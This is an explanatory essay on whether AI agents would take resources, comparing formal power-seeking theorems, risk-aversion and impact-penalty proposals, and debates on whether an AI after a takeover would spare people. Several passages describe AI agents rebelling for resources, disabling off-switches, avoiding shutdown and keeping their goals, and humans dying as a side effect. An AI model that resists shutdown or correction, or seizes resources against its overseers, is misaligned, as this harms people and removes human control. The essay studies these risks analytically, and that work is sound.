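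Discounting gives the agent no reason to refuse fuel that is available at once, and it can make extraction more destructive by removing the reason to extract slowly. Suppose a forest of 100 trees supports a harvest of 5 a year indefinitely, and the agent's utility rises by the same amount with every tree it fells. If the agent multiplies the value of each year's timber by 0.99 for every year of delay, the steady harvest is worth 500 trees today, so it keeps the forest. If it multiplies by 0.9, the steady harvest is worth only 50, so it fells all 100 trees now.

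### Risk-averse agents

Another proposal is to make AI systems averse to risk. An agent is risk-averse in resources if it prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average. This has no effect in the regional model, because the agent picks the strategy with the highest score, and applying any rising curve to the total score, however flat the curve becomes, leaves the strategies in the same order.

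Risk aversion can affect whether an agent takes resources when the attempt might fail. In the drill example, an agent that values the total score linearly drills if the chance of success is above 50 per cent. A risk-averse agent might instead value a total score of x at 1 − e^(−0.1x), which rises quickly and then levels off towards 1. This agent drills only if the chance is above about 73 per cent, though both agents drill if success is certain.

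Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from a research organisation, applies the same kind of curve to an AI's wealth in dollars:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Suppose such an AI believes that a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning it the whole universe and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Its developers offer it a payment of x dollars for cooperating, and it believes there is a 51 per cent chance that they will pay. However large the universe is, winning it is worth at most 1, so rebellion is worth at most 0.5. The AI cooperates if

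0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which holds once x passes 100 × ln 51, or just over $393. A risk-neutral AI would need an offer of nearly the entire universe at the same odds.

The proposal makes the largest and riskiest kind of taking unattractive, but Forethought acknowledges that the AI would still want resources, because its utility still rises with every dollar. Forethought expects that training an AI not to care about resources at all might be extremely difficult, and proposes shaping the desire instead. The protection weakens as the AI's power grows, because an AI that is nearly certain a rebellion would succeed will still rebel. An AI with that certainty is also the most like the agent in the regional model, which knows exactly what its actions will do.

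Too much risk aversion brings back a smaller version of the problem. Taking a little from an unguarded region carries little risk, so risk aversion does little to discourage it. Suppose the AI can either cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of getting away with it. With the curve above, it cooperates. If the coefficient in the exponent were 0.1 instead of 0.01, it would steal, because $10 would give it more than half the utility of having the whole universe.

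Diminishing returns, where each extra resource is worth less to an AI than the one before, would limit how much it takes only if it also had some reason not to take resources, such as a small concern for the region. In the inspection example, each unit of fuel is worth half as much as the last, yet an indifferent agent takes them all. This casts doubt on a suggestion from a reader of Forethought's newsletter that diminishing returns would also stop an AI that had finished its task from using up the world's resources to make sure it had succeeded.

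Attitudes to risk can also come from an agent's circumstances. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies agents that may have to stop when their resources run out, and finds that this can make them either avoid risks or seek them. An agent with a comfortable reserve has a lot to lose from a gamble that could empty it, while one that will run out tomorrow anyway may do best by taking a gamble that is unlikely to succeed.

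In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) test whether training can make language models risk-averse. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes gambles and tested it on gambles with astronomically high stakes. Before training, it chose the safe "cooperate" option 2 per cent of the time. Training on example answers raised this to around 70 per cent, and the weakest method, which adjusts the model's internal activations, raised it to 39 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect is not yet consistent enough to serve as a failsafe. Training that leaves a model rejecting the safe option about three times in ten would be a poor safeguard against even a single takeover attempt.

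Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if the description were always in their prompt. They then changed the form of the test, for instance by replacing numerical probabilities with words or hiding the decision inside a larger task. On average, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose the intended option 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained directly on the original test. With the two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. One of those models also became too cautious, refusing favourable bets that an agent with the target degree of risk aversion would accept.

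All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. That could reduce slow extraction or, as with the forest, make extraction faster. Both papers mostly test what a model says it would choose in an invented situation, which is weak evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity to take something.

### Penalties on impact

Changing the agent's attitude to risk leaves taking itself free of charge. An impact penalty puts a price on it. Turner's thesis develops one such method, attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing its own ability to achieve a range of other goals:

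adjusted reward = reward − λ × (total change in ability) / (total ability if it does nothing)

The designer chooses the other goals, which can be random, and measures each change against what the agent could achieve if it did nothing at that step. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the agent could pursue three other goals, and its ability to achieve each is 5 without a unit of fuel and 7 with one. Mining the fuel raises its total ability from 15 to 21, for a penalty of (6/15)λ, or 0.4λ. Using the fuel to build lowers the total back to 15, for a further penalty of (6/21)λ, or about 0.29λ. The building is worth 10, so the agent mines and builds if λ is below about 14.6 and otherwise does nothing. An agent with no use for the fuel leaves it alone at any λ above zero, because mining brings a penalty and no reward. The penalty therefore breaks the ties that allow a satiated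 agent to take resources, but a large enough λ also stops an agent from taking resources it could use.

Turner penalises an agent for gaining ability as well as for losing it, because an agent can become harder to correct without losing any ability. If its designers are about to switch it off, hiding from them leaves it better able to achieve almost any goal than it would be after shutdown, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In one of his small grid worlds, agents penalised only for losses disabled their off-switch, whereas agents using the full method left it alone. The full method also avoided the side effects being tested in four other worlds.

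The comparison with doing nothing is hard to get right. If the agent compares the world with how it would be had it never acted, it may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and then put the vase back to be destroyed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoids this but creates another problem, discussed in Turner's interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Suppose an agent opens a door, and the wind will wreck the room unless the agent closes it. Doing nothing now means letting the room be wrecked, so the agent is penalised for preventing the damage. Delayed effects can also escape the penalty. In the thesis, a version of the agent that looked only one step ahead disabled the off-switch, because nearly all of the benefit came later.

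The penalty's weight, λ, is a problem too. In the grid worlds, a version of the agent with λ above 1 never reached its goal, because the penalty for ending the task exceeded the reward. Developers therefore have to allow some impact, and Turner told AXRP that this had made him less hopeful about using such penalties on very powerful systems. Competing companies would be under pressure to allow a little more impact each time, and some would probably allow too much.

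### How widely is taking optimal?

The table shows the results for agents that maximise fully and can get resources from a region they do not otherwise value. The regional model does not include a way to count goals, so any claim about "most" depends on which goals agents actually have.

| Conditions | Taking is optimal for | Taking is required for |
|---|---|---|
| The region has a free lunch, and taking or storing resources costs nothing elsewhere | every goal | goals with a use for the resources that the agent cannot otherwise fill |
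| The same, and more resources always raise the best possible score | every goal | every goal |
| Taking or storing resources has a small cost, or the agent slightly prefers the region untouched | most goals, if most have a use worth more than that cost | the same goals |
| Taking damages regions the agent values, may fail, comes late, provokes a response or yields a specialised resource | only the goals that gain more than they lose | the same goals |
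| A penalty on taking exceeds anything the agent could gain by it | no goal | no goal |

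## Would the agent trade with, ignore or spare the people in a region?

If people live in region h, an agent that takes everything useful from it will probably kill them. Some critics think an agent that didn't care about people still wouldn't harm them, because it could gain more by trading with them or get all the energy it wanted from elsewhere. Others think an AI would probably care about people a little, and that this might be enough for it to spare them.

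### Trade

Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute the case for trade to two writers. J. Storrs Hall (2007) expected powerful AI systems to behave ethically because they would gain from trade, and wrote that "in a surprisingly strong sense, ethics and science are the same thing". Mark Waser (2008) argued that cooperation and trade are convergent instrumental goals, so intelligent systems would have to become ethical.

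The three theorems allow for trade, because buying fuel in region h is as much a non-null action as mining it. The agent chooses whichever plan scores higher. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent with no preferences about h will trade only while trading yields more than taking. They accept Waser's view where trade is the easiest way to get resources, but they think this is a reasonable assumption only if the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. An agent with what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody can stop it, could get far more by rearranging the region than by trading.

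Defenders of trade often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2024) illustrates this with two countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| | Time to make 10 hotdogs | Time to make 15 buns | Total work without trade | Total work with trade |
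|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia bakes 30 extra buns and trades them to Sylvania for 15 hotdogs. This saves both countries time, even though Sylvania is slower at making both foods, because they give up different amounts of one food to make the other. To make 10 hotdogs, Freedonia gives up 22.5 buns, while Sylvania gives up only 15.

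This doesn't protect Sylvania if Freedonia can take its land. Suppose Sylvania's people need 30 hotdogs and 30 buns to live and can work for at most 50 hours. If they make only hotdogs, they will have 50, and can offer 20 of them for 30 buns. Freedonia would need 12 hours to make those 20 hotdogs itself and 8 hours to bake the buns, so trading saves it at most 4 hours. If using its machines on Sylvania's land would save Freedonia 6 hours, after subtracting the work of seizing the land, it would do better to seize the land than to trade.

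Yudkowsky points out that comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work did not always cover the cost of their hay. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, also uses the horse example, and adds that a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange people's atoms into a better trading partner. That would require far more technology than seizing land, but the argument against relying on trade does not depend on the AI having this ability.

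An agent can also trade with a region for a while and then take its resources. Suppose trading with region h yields one unit of fuel per step, while stripping it yields five units once and ends the trade. Over ten steps, trading throughout yields 10 units, but trading for nine steps and stripping h on the tenth yields 14. If the agent still has time to use the fuel, it will choose the second plan, and the people in h will see only honest trade until the tenth step. The plan depends on the agent knowing when the last step will come. An agent with no fixed end would weigh the five units against all the trade still to come, and might never strip the region.

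### Abundance

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also report Frank Tipler's (2015) argument that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. They reply that an indifferent agent could use Earth's resources as well as the larger supplies elsewhere. This reply holds unless stripping Earth uses up more resources than it yields.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" argues that the agent probably would not trade with, ignore or spare the people in a region. It cites Robert Freitas for estimates that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, while the plants and other living matter on it store about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. It also notes that humans have easily got more out of the biosphere than they spent doing so.

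By these figures, the stored energy equals about ten days of sunlight. Burning all the living matter on land would give an agent less energy than the Sun gives off in a ten-thousandth of a second. An indifferent agent would still burn it if it could use the energy and if getting it took less energy than the burning released.

Tipler's argument has some force while equipment is scarce. Suppose a machine can collect 5 units a day in region h or 50 near the Sun. The agent would collect 45 fewer units a day by sending it to h, so it would leave h alone. But if the agent can keep building machines, it will eventually run out of better places to put them, and one more machine in h will be worth building if it collects more resources than were used to build it. Plentiful resources elsewhere would then delay the agent from taking those in h, but wouldn't prevent it.

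Yudkowsky's essay illustrates the reply to Tipler with money. He imagines that superintelligences build a shell around the Sun to capture all of its light. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so leaving a hole for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up that fraction of the light. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but his wealth alone is no reason to expect that he would want to.

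Yudkowsky also points out an AI that did want people to live would not need a large solar system to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone could live on 800 gigawatts, which is a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. The size of the solar system therefore matters little to the argument, whether or not the AI cares about people.

The reply assumes that the AI can always use more energy. Yudkowsky thinks that if training gave an AI a goal with a hundred parts, at least one of them could probably always be advanced a little further with more energy. A minor interest with linear returns had this effect in the earlier example of dividing resources between regions. The analogy with Arnault gives no evidence about whether training would produce such a goal.

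The Sun keeps Earth warm and is also the nearest large supply of resources. According to *On Eating the Sun*, an essay about the Sun as raw material for computers, it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. Soares notes that an AI could kill everyone without touching anything on Earth, because the planet would freeze if the AI enclosed the Sun or took it apart.

The regional model leaves out such damage from one region to another. In the earlier example of the muddied river, the damage deterred the agent only because it valued the river. An agent indifferent to h has no such reason to leave the Sun alone, so people could die in a region from which it had taken nothing. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares describes human deaths as a side effect of AIs using the world's resources for their own ends.

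A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the copy of Yudkowsky's essay on the forum LessWrong, agreed that superintelligences would not spare the sunlight if they did not care about people. The argument over slight concern is about whether they would care about people at all.

### Slight concern

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, debated this with Soares in the comments on two of Soares's posts. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, and objected to claims that the chance was close to 100 per cent.

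In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimated that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. He thought sparing people would reduce the AI's resources mainly through delay, since keeping Earth habitable might slow its expansion by about a month. Delay loses resources because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are steadily passing out of reach. With so little to gain, he argued, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide what the AI did. For comparison, he put a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100 a year, and said that most societies would spend much more than that on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods they were fairly sure did not exist.

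Christiano also gave a reason to expect such a preference. In the comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he pointed out that humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, even creatures with no power over them. In Soares's paraphrase of the argument, humans are the only minds of this kind anyone has seen, and they turned out to care, so one might start with a 50 per cent chance that another such mind will care too. Details of human history might lower that to 10 per cent, but not to 0.1 per cent.

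Soares disagreed on two points. He thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment. He also thinks that a small amount of care could easily be directed at the wrong thing. He said he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. An AI might similarly care about "something kinda like humans" and replace humans with an improved version. Soares thought this moderately likely, and did not count it as survival.

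Christiano replied that people who try to help a creature usually try something else if it strongly dislikes the help. In his view, avoiding murder does not require a rare and precise form of caring. Oliver Habryka, another participant, was less confident that kindness towards existing creatures would last. He expected an AI that cared about anything human-like to favour an ideal far removed from actual people.

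Theorem 3 helps to separate these disagreements. It guarantees that the agent takes something from region h if its gain elsewhere is larger than the range of its utility in h:

U(b) − u > Δuₕ

Christiano argues that the left-hand side is tiny and the right-hand side is probably larger. Soares doubts that the right-hand side is above zero in any way that helps people. If it is above zero, he expects the agent's favourite state of h to contain no people.

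The inequality can't be used to settle that last point, because the range does not show how the agent ranks living people. In the table below, one unit is a billionth of everything the agent could achieve elsewhere. A stripped region is worth 0 to every agent, but stripping h adds one unit to the agent's score elsewhere. Replacing the people with something else uses up one unit.

| Agent's attitude to h | Value of people as they are | Value of the replacement | Score if it strips h | Score if it leaves h alone | Score if it replaces people |
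|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | −1 |
| Cares too little | 0.5 | 0 | **1** | 0.5 | −1 |
| Cares enough | 10 | 5 | 1 | **10** | 4 |
| Prefers a replacement | 10 | 100 | 1 | 10 | **99** |

Theorem 3 covers only the agents in the first two rows, for which the gain of one unit is larger than the range. Of the other two agents, one spares people and the other replaces them, although both value people equally. Something similar happened to the Bit Universe's inhabitants, who lost their pattern because the agent preferred 1s.

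A preference about people could also be hostile. One participant asked why an AI with a trillionth part kindness would not also have a trillionth part enjoyment of its enemies' suffering. Christiano agreed that an AI might well want things for people that conflict with what they want for themselves. He disputed only the claim that it would probably have no preference either way and would kill them just for their atoms.

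Christiano's estimate of the left-hand side is plausible for a patient agent with no rivals, and those who replied to him hardly dispute it. For the right-hand side, Christiano gives one example, and Soares argues from how many ways there are to care. Neither the example nor the argument is strong enough to support a probability close to 0 or 1.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), which he describes as low-effort, estimates how likely an AI that had taken over would be to spare people. Greenblatt agrees that sparing them would probably take well under a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 20 per cent likely that a small motive would not be enough. After adding other causes of death, such as fighting during the takeover,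 he puts the chance of extinction given a takeover at about 25 per cent. He expects about half of the people alive to die, averaged over all the outcomes.

These figures are personal guesses, and the reasons a small motive might fail are more useful than the totals. An AI might be impatient. If it valued everything 1 per cent less for each month of delay, it would lose a hundredth of the total value by waiting a month, which is ten million times the billionth in Greenblatt's estimate. It might also never get round to acting on such a small priority, as often happens in human organisations.

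Greenblatt also says that leaving Earth's environment intact would take more of an AI's resources than keeping people alive in a shelter. Running digital copies of their brains would take less still, perhaps only a trillionth of the AI's resources. An AI that cared only slightly about people could therefore save them without preserving the oceans.

A reader of Redwood Research's notes put the chance that an AI would have even a small motive to spare people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The reader argued that an AI would care about actual people only if its training had gone right in so many ways that it would probably not have taken over at all. This is a good reason to doubt that developers would instil concern for people yet fail to prevent a takeover. It is a weaker argument against concern that arises by accident, as Christiano thinks human concern for other species did.

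### When others can respond

In the regional model, people have no strategy of their own. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that it can handle other agents only if the main agent can somehow predict what its actions will lead to in the regions where they live. A modeller can write into the rules for h that its inhabitants burn their fuel when the agent invades, so that the agent gains nothing by invading and may trade instead. But the modeller must fix that response in advance, so the model can't represent deterrence that depends on what each side expects the other to do. Real people would choose partly according to what they expected the agent to do, and the agent might doubt their threat, since burning the fuel would hurt them too.

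The regional model also leaves out bargaining. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia gains if it gets more than about 13.3 hotdogs for its 30 buns, and Sylvania gains if it gives fewer than 20. Any number in between benefits both, but they would have to agree on one. The regional model treats the exchange as an action with a fixed result, so whoever writes the model chooses the number.

If people can respond to the agent, it may have a reason to harm them besides taking their resources. Soares argues that a humanity that had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first, and that killing people would be easier than guarding against this. Christiano thinks this holds only for a fairly weak AI. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could devote less than a trillionth of its resources to security and have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious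 trouble from humans.

Rival AIs could change the calculation much more. Suppose two equally powerful AIs will each get half of everything if neither strips Earth, but if only one strips it, that one will expand a little faster and get everything. Stripping Earth is then worth half of everything to either AI, 500 million times more than the billionth it was worth to an agent acting alone. If both strip it, each still gets half, but the people are gone. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

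Both AIs in the example could do equally well by agreeing to leave Earth alone, and either would have a reason to propose this if it cared about people even slightly. But a comment on Soares's post pointed out that several AIs could divide the universe among themselves, including the gains from taking the biosphere apart, and leave humanity out of the negotiations.

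## How does the result compare with other formal results on power-seeking?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems don't show how many goals meet their conditions. The share might be one in a thousand or nearly all, and instrumental convergence is a claim about that share. Other theorists have tried to prove results about most goals directly, but their conclusions depend heavily on how they define "most".

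### Counting goals by swapping rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses Markov decision processes with finitely many states. At each step the agent chooses an action, which takes it to a new state, possibly at random. Its goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. The agent receives the reward of every state it visits, but a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient agent. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected total.

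They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and write their measure of it in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest total the agent can get from state s under reward function R, and the average is over a probability distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward. The fraction in front turns the total over many steps into an amount per step, which stays bounded as γ approaches 1.

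Suppose a robot stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a dock, where the robot switches off for good. The right door leads to a workshop, where the robot can stay or go on to a garden and remain there. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1, the dock has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the workshop has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

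This shows that the workshop is better on average, but the result depends on the distribution of rewards. A distribution concentrated on reward functions that give the dock a high reward would give the dock the most POWER. To get a claim that doesn't depend on this choice, Turner and colleagues consider all permutations of any reward function, which are the functions that assign the same numbers to different states. An action "tends" to be optimal compared with another if, for every reward function, at least as many permutations favour the first as favour the second.

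The table shows the vote in the robot example when the dock, workshop and garden have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The hall has a reward of 0, which the robot gets whichever door it takes. Each value is a discounted average of the rewards that follow.

| Dock | Workshop | Garden | Value of left | Value of right, γ = 0.9 | Value of right, γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | **2.9** | **2.3** |
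| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | **2.8** | 1.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | **3** | **3** |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | **3** | **3** |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Bold marks the cases in which the robot goes right. The patient robot goes right under four of the six permutations. The impatient one goes right under only three, because it won't accept a low reward in the workshop to reach a high one in the garden. The remaining permutations, which give the hall some other reward, split in the same proportions.

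The table also shows why the left door can never get more votes than the right. Its rows come in pairs that differ only by swapping the rewards of the dock and the workshop. Whenever the robot prefers left, the swapped reward function makes it prefer right, since it can stay in the workshop just as it would have stayed in the dock. The garden is an extra option that can only add votes for the right. Turner and colleagues prove in general that if the futures available after one action contain a copy of those available after another, and the agent can't reach either set of states by some other route, then the first action tends to be optimal at every discount rate. If the first action also offers something extra that is worth having, it gets more votes at some discount rates, although it may still tie at others, as it does here at γ = 0.3.

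They need less symmetry for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward. Such an agent tends not to end up in any particular state if there are others where it could stay. They apply this to Pac-Man. Being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of other possible endings, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most look nothing like the game's real score. By the same reasoning, an agent that can be switched off will usually do better by avoiding shutdown.

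"Most" here means at least half of the permutations, weighted equally. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice. They also caution that their theorems cover optimal policies, which trained systems rarely have, and do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Open options and resources

Resources do not appear in any of these theorems. A state is just a point that the agent can move to, and nothing in the model represents fuel or machines that the agent could take from one place and use in another. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

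The fuel example shows why the step from options to resources needs its own proof. Without the time limit, the agent can reach three states and stay in any of them: a full deposit and no building, an empty deposit with the fuel in hand, and an empty deposit with a finished building. Suppose the agent is extremely patient and its rewards are again random numbers from 0 to 1. Before it mines, its POWER is 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws. Mining lowers its POWER to 2/3, because it can never refill the deposit and only two states remain available. Yet mining is optimal for two thirds of the reward functions, because two of the three states can be reached only by mining.

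So in this example most agents take the resource, and taking it lowers their power as Turner and colleagues measure it. Their appendix contains an environment with the same four figures, which they use to show that it is not true by definition that optimal policies seek POWER. Their theorem about keeping options open doesn't apply to the fuel example, because an agent that waits can still mine later. Elsewhere they expect most agents to avoid immediately smashing a vase, because that would permanently remove options, as emptying a deposit does.

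The fuel example also shows how different the two classes of goals are. The agent in the regional model values a building at 10 and is indifferent to the deposit. If we assign the 10 to each of the three states in turn, we get one agent that wants the building, one that wants to keep the fuel in hand, and one that wants a full deposit. The last agent leaves the deposit alone. Turner and colleagues count its goal as one of the three, while Theorem 2 excludes it because the agent isn't indifferent to h.

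### Dreamland

Thorstad raises an objection to counting permutations. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move around within the network but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so by Turner and colleagues' theorem most reward functions favour entering it.

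In the robot example, a patient robot chose the dock in one third of the permutations. If the dock had three rooms and the robot could stay in any of them, the dock would contain three of the five possible destinations, and the robot would choose it in three fifths of the permutations. With 98 rooms, the robot would choose the dock in 98 per cent of them.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two bad choices. If they accept the conclusion, the danger is easy to remove, because designers only need to tell their agents about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the rooms are much the same and value them alike, they give up the style of argument that made shutdown look unattractive.

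The second reply is surely right, and it weakens the counting argument. How many permutations favour an action depends on how finely the modeller divides up the states, and nothing in the mathematics determines which divisions matter to an agent. A defender could say that the world outside a computer contains more varied outcomes than the dock. But a computer also has an enormous number of internal states, so the defender has to claim that real goals distinguish between outcomes in the world more than between internal states. That is plausible for many goals, but the counting argument was supposed to work without such assumptions about goals.

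Thorstad's easy remedy fails for the same reason. An agent that wants a garden and gives every room in Dreamland a reward of zero will go to the garden, however many rooms there are. Dreamland would make agents safe only if their goals were random permutations. The theorem is still correct about votes, but a majority of votes is a poor guide to what any given agent will do.

Thorstad adds that an agent "maximizes her values and not involutions thereof", where an involution is a permutation that swaps pairs of states. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers gives a possible set of values, but not one he could easily have had. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible crimes increases the number of permutations that favour crime without making him more likely to commit one. Most later theorems of this kind, including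 one by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about trained agents, build on Turner and colleagues' model, so the question of which permutations are likely applies to them too.

Thorstad has separate objections to the regional model, but Dreamland does not affect its theorems. The theorems compare an agent's best score with and without the resources from h, and splitting one state into a hundred with the same utility changes neither score.

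### Drawing desires at random

Instead of counting permutations, one can draw an agent's desires at random and calculate how likely it is to choose each action. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, does this for a superintelligent agent called Sia. There are finitely many ways the world could turn out, or "worlds", and a number for each one represents how well it satisfies Sia's desires. The numbers are random, subject to these assumptions:

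- the expected number is the same for every world;
- each number is as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it;
- the numbers are independent, so learning how much Sia likes one world reveals nothing about how much she likes another;
- the distribution of each number is continuous, which rules out ties between worlds.

Gallow also assumes that no world can result from two different actions. A world where Sia gets a building by mining is therefore different from one where she gets an identical building by trading, and she may prefer one to the other. Gallow points out that the regional model and Turner and colleagues' work both begin without this assumption.

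In a single choice between two actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, whatever the actions are. Every set of desires has a mirror image, in which a world that was 3 above the average is 3 below it. The mirror image reverses all of Sia's preferences and is as likely as the original. So if Sia must either mine the deposit or leave it alone, and has nothing to decide afterwards, there is a 50 per cent chance that she mines it.

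With three or more actions the odds can differ, and Gallow finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. This result also assumes that the numbers all come from the same normal distribution (a bell curve). Suppose Sia can have one outcome for certain or choose either of two coin tosses, each between two other outcomes. A coin toss averages two random numbers, which tends to pull its value towards the middle. The certain outcome is therefore more often the best of the three and also more often the worst. Sia chooses it about 37 per cent of the time and each coin toss about 32 per cent. In general, when there are n actions, Sia has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given one, which is 25 per cent for three actions.

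Sia is also biased towards having more choices later. Suppose there are five prizes, one a day, and each day she can take that day's prize or wait for the next. On the first day she compares the first prize with the best of the other four. If the values she places on the prizes all come from the same distribution, she waits in four cases out of five.

The same mechanism usually favours keeping her present desires. If she keeps them, she can choose the better of outcomes a and b, but if she changes them, she will certainly choose a. With identical distributions for these three possible worlds, she keeps her desires two times in three. Gallow accepts desire preservation as the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of convergent goals.

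Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. A bias towards having further choices need not favour survival, as a game of Russian roulette shows. In each round, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her and otherwise leads to another round. Most of the plans she could adopt begin with playing, so if she picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably play.

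"Convergent" here also means only that Sia is more likely to choose an action than if she picked from the list at random, so she may still be unlikely to choose it. Gallow notes that someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to say either.

These findings do not contradict the regional theorems, because they concern different agents. Sia's utilities are continuous and independent, so the probability that she values two given worlds equally is zero. The probability that she is indifferent to region h is therefore also zero, which means that the agent described in Theorem 2 never appears in Gallow's sample. Sia has preferences about every possible arrangement of the deposit, and they are typically as strong as her preferences about the building.

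Which sample is more realistic depends on where goals come from. Goals that people can write down, such as proving a theorem or making paperclips, involve very few features of the world, so an agent with such a goal is indifferent to most of the rest. If AI systems have goals like these, independent random draws understate how many would take resources from h. Gallow concludes that we need empirical research on what future systems will want, and the regional model seems to need the same research.

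### Three strengths of convergence

Tarsney wanted a more general result because he thinks the existing theorems, though valuable, assume too much about agents' goals and the decisions they face. His example of assuming too much about decisions is Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, which divides the universe into regions with fixed rules for how each region changes and what it returns. He argues that a result that needs such rules gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations. This criticism is fair, but his remark that the theorems assume a discounted sum of rewards over time fits Turner and colleagues' work and not the original regional model, which scores only the final state and doesn't discount.

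Tarsney uses decision trees in which the agent chooses the branch at some points and chance determines it at others. Every path ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. A plan for the whole tree produces a lottery, which is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. An agent's power at any point in the tree depends on the set of lotteries it can still choose from.

Tarsney also draws goals at random, but from a wider family of distributions than Gallow's. Each distribution must treat all outcomes alike, so that swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change a utility function's probability. It must not rule out any kind of utility function, and must give zero probability to agents that value every outcome equally. The utilities of different outcomes needn't be independent. Tarsney then defines three strengths of convergence for an agent choosing between two parts of a tree.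 Power is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the part with more power as the other part, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it is certain to. Each must hold for every distribution in the family.

The answer depends on what "more power" means. The table gives Tarsney's four definitions, with the strongest kind of convergence he proves for each.

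| Name | The agent has more power in one part of the tree than in another if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it can get every lottery available in the other part, and some more | strict |
| Interiority | it can get every lottery available in the other part, and can also adjust each of them slightly in any direction | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | weak |
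| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | strict |

Having an extra unit of fuel in the pool comes close to satisfying inclusion, because the agent can always leave it unused. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power could even satisfy interiority if having more of them made the agent better at achieving anything, though he admits that this requires considerable idealisation. Where interiority holds, any agent with preferences will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to gain power, so the result is not limited to cases where gaining power is risk-free.

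Mining the deposit meets neither of the first two definitions. If the agent has only one chance to mine, leaving the fuel alone guarantees a full deposit, which mining makes impossible. Mining still counts as more powerful under permuted inclusion because it leaves two possible endings instead of one, so a random agent is at least as likely to mine as not.

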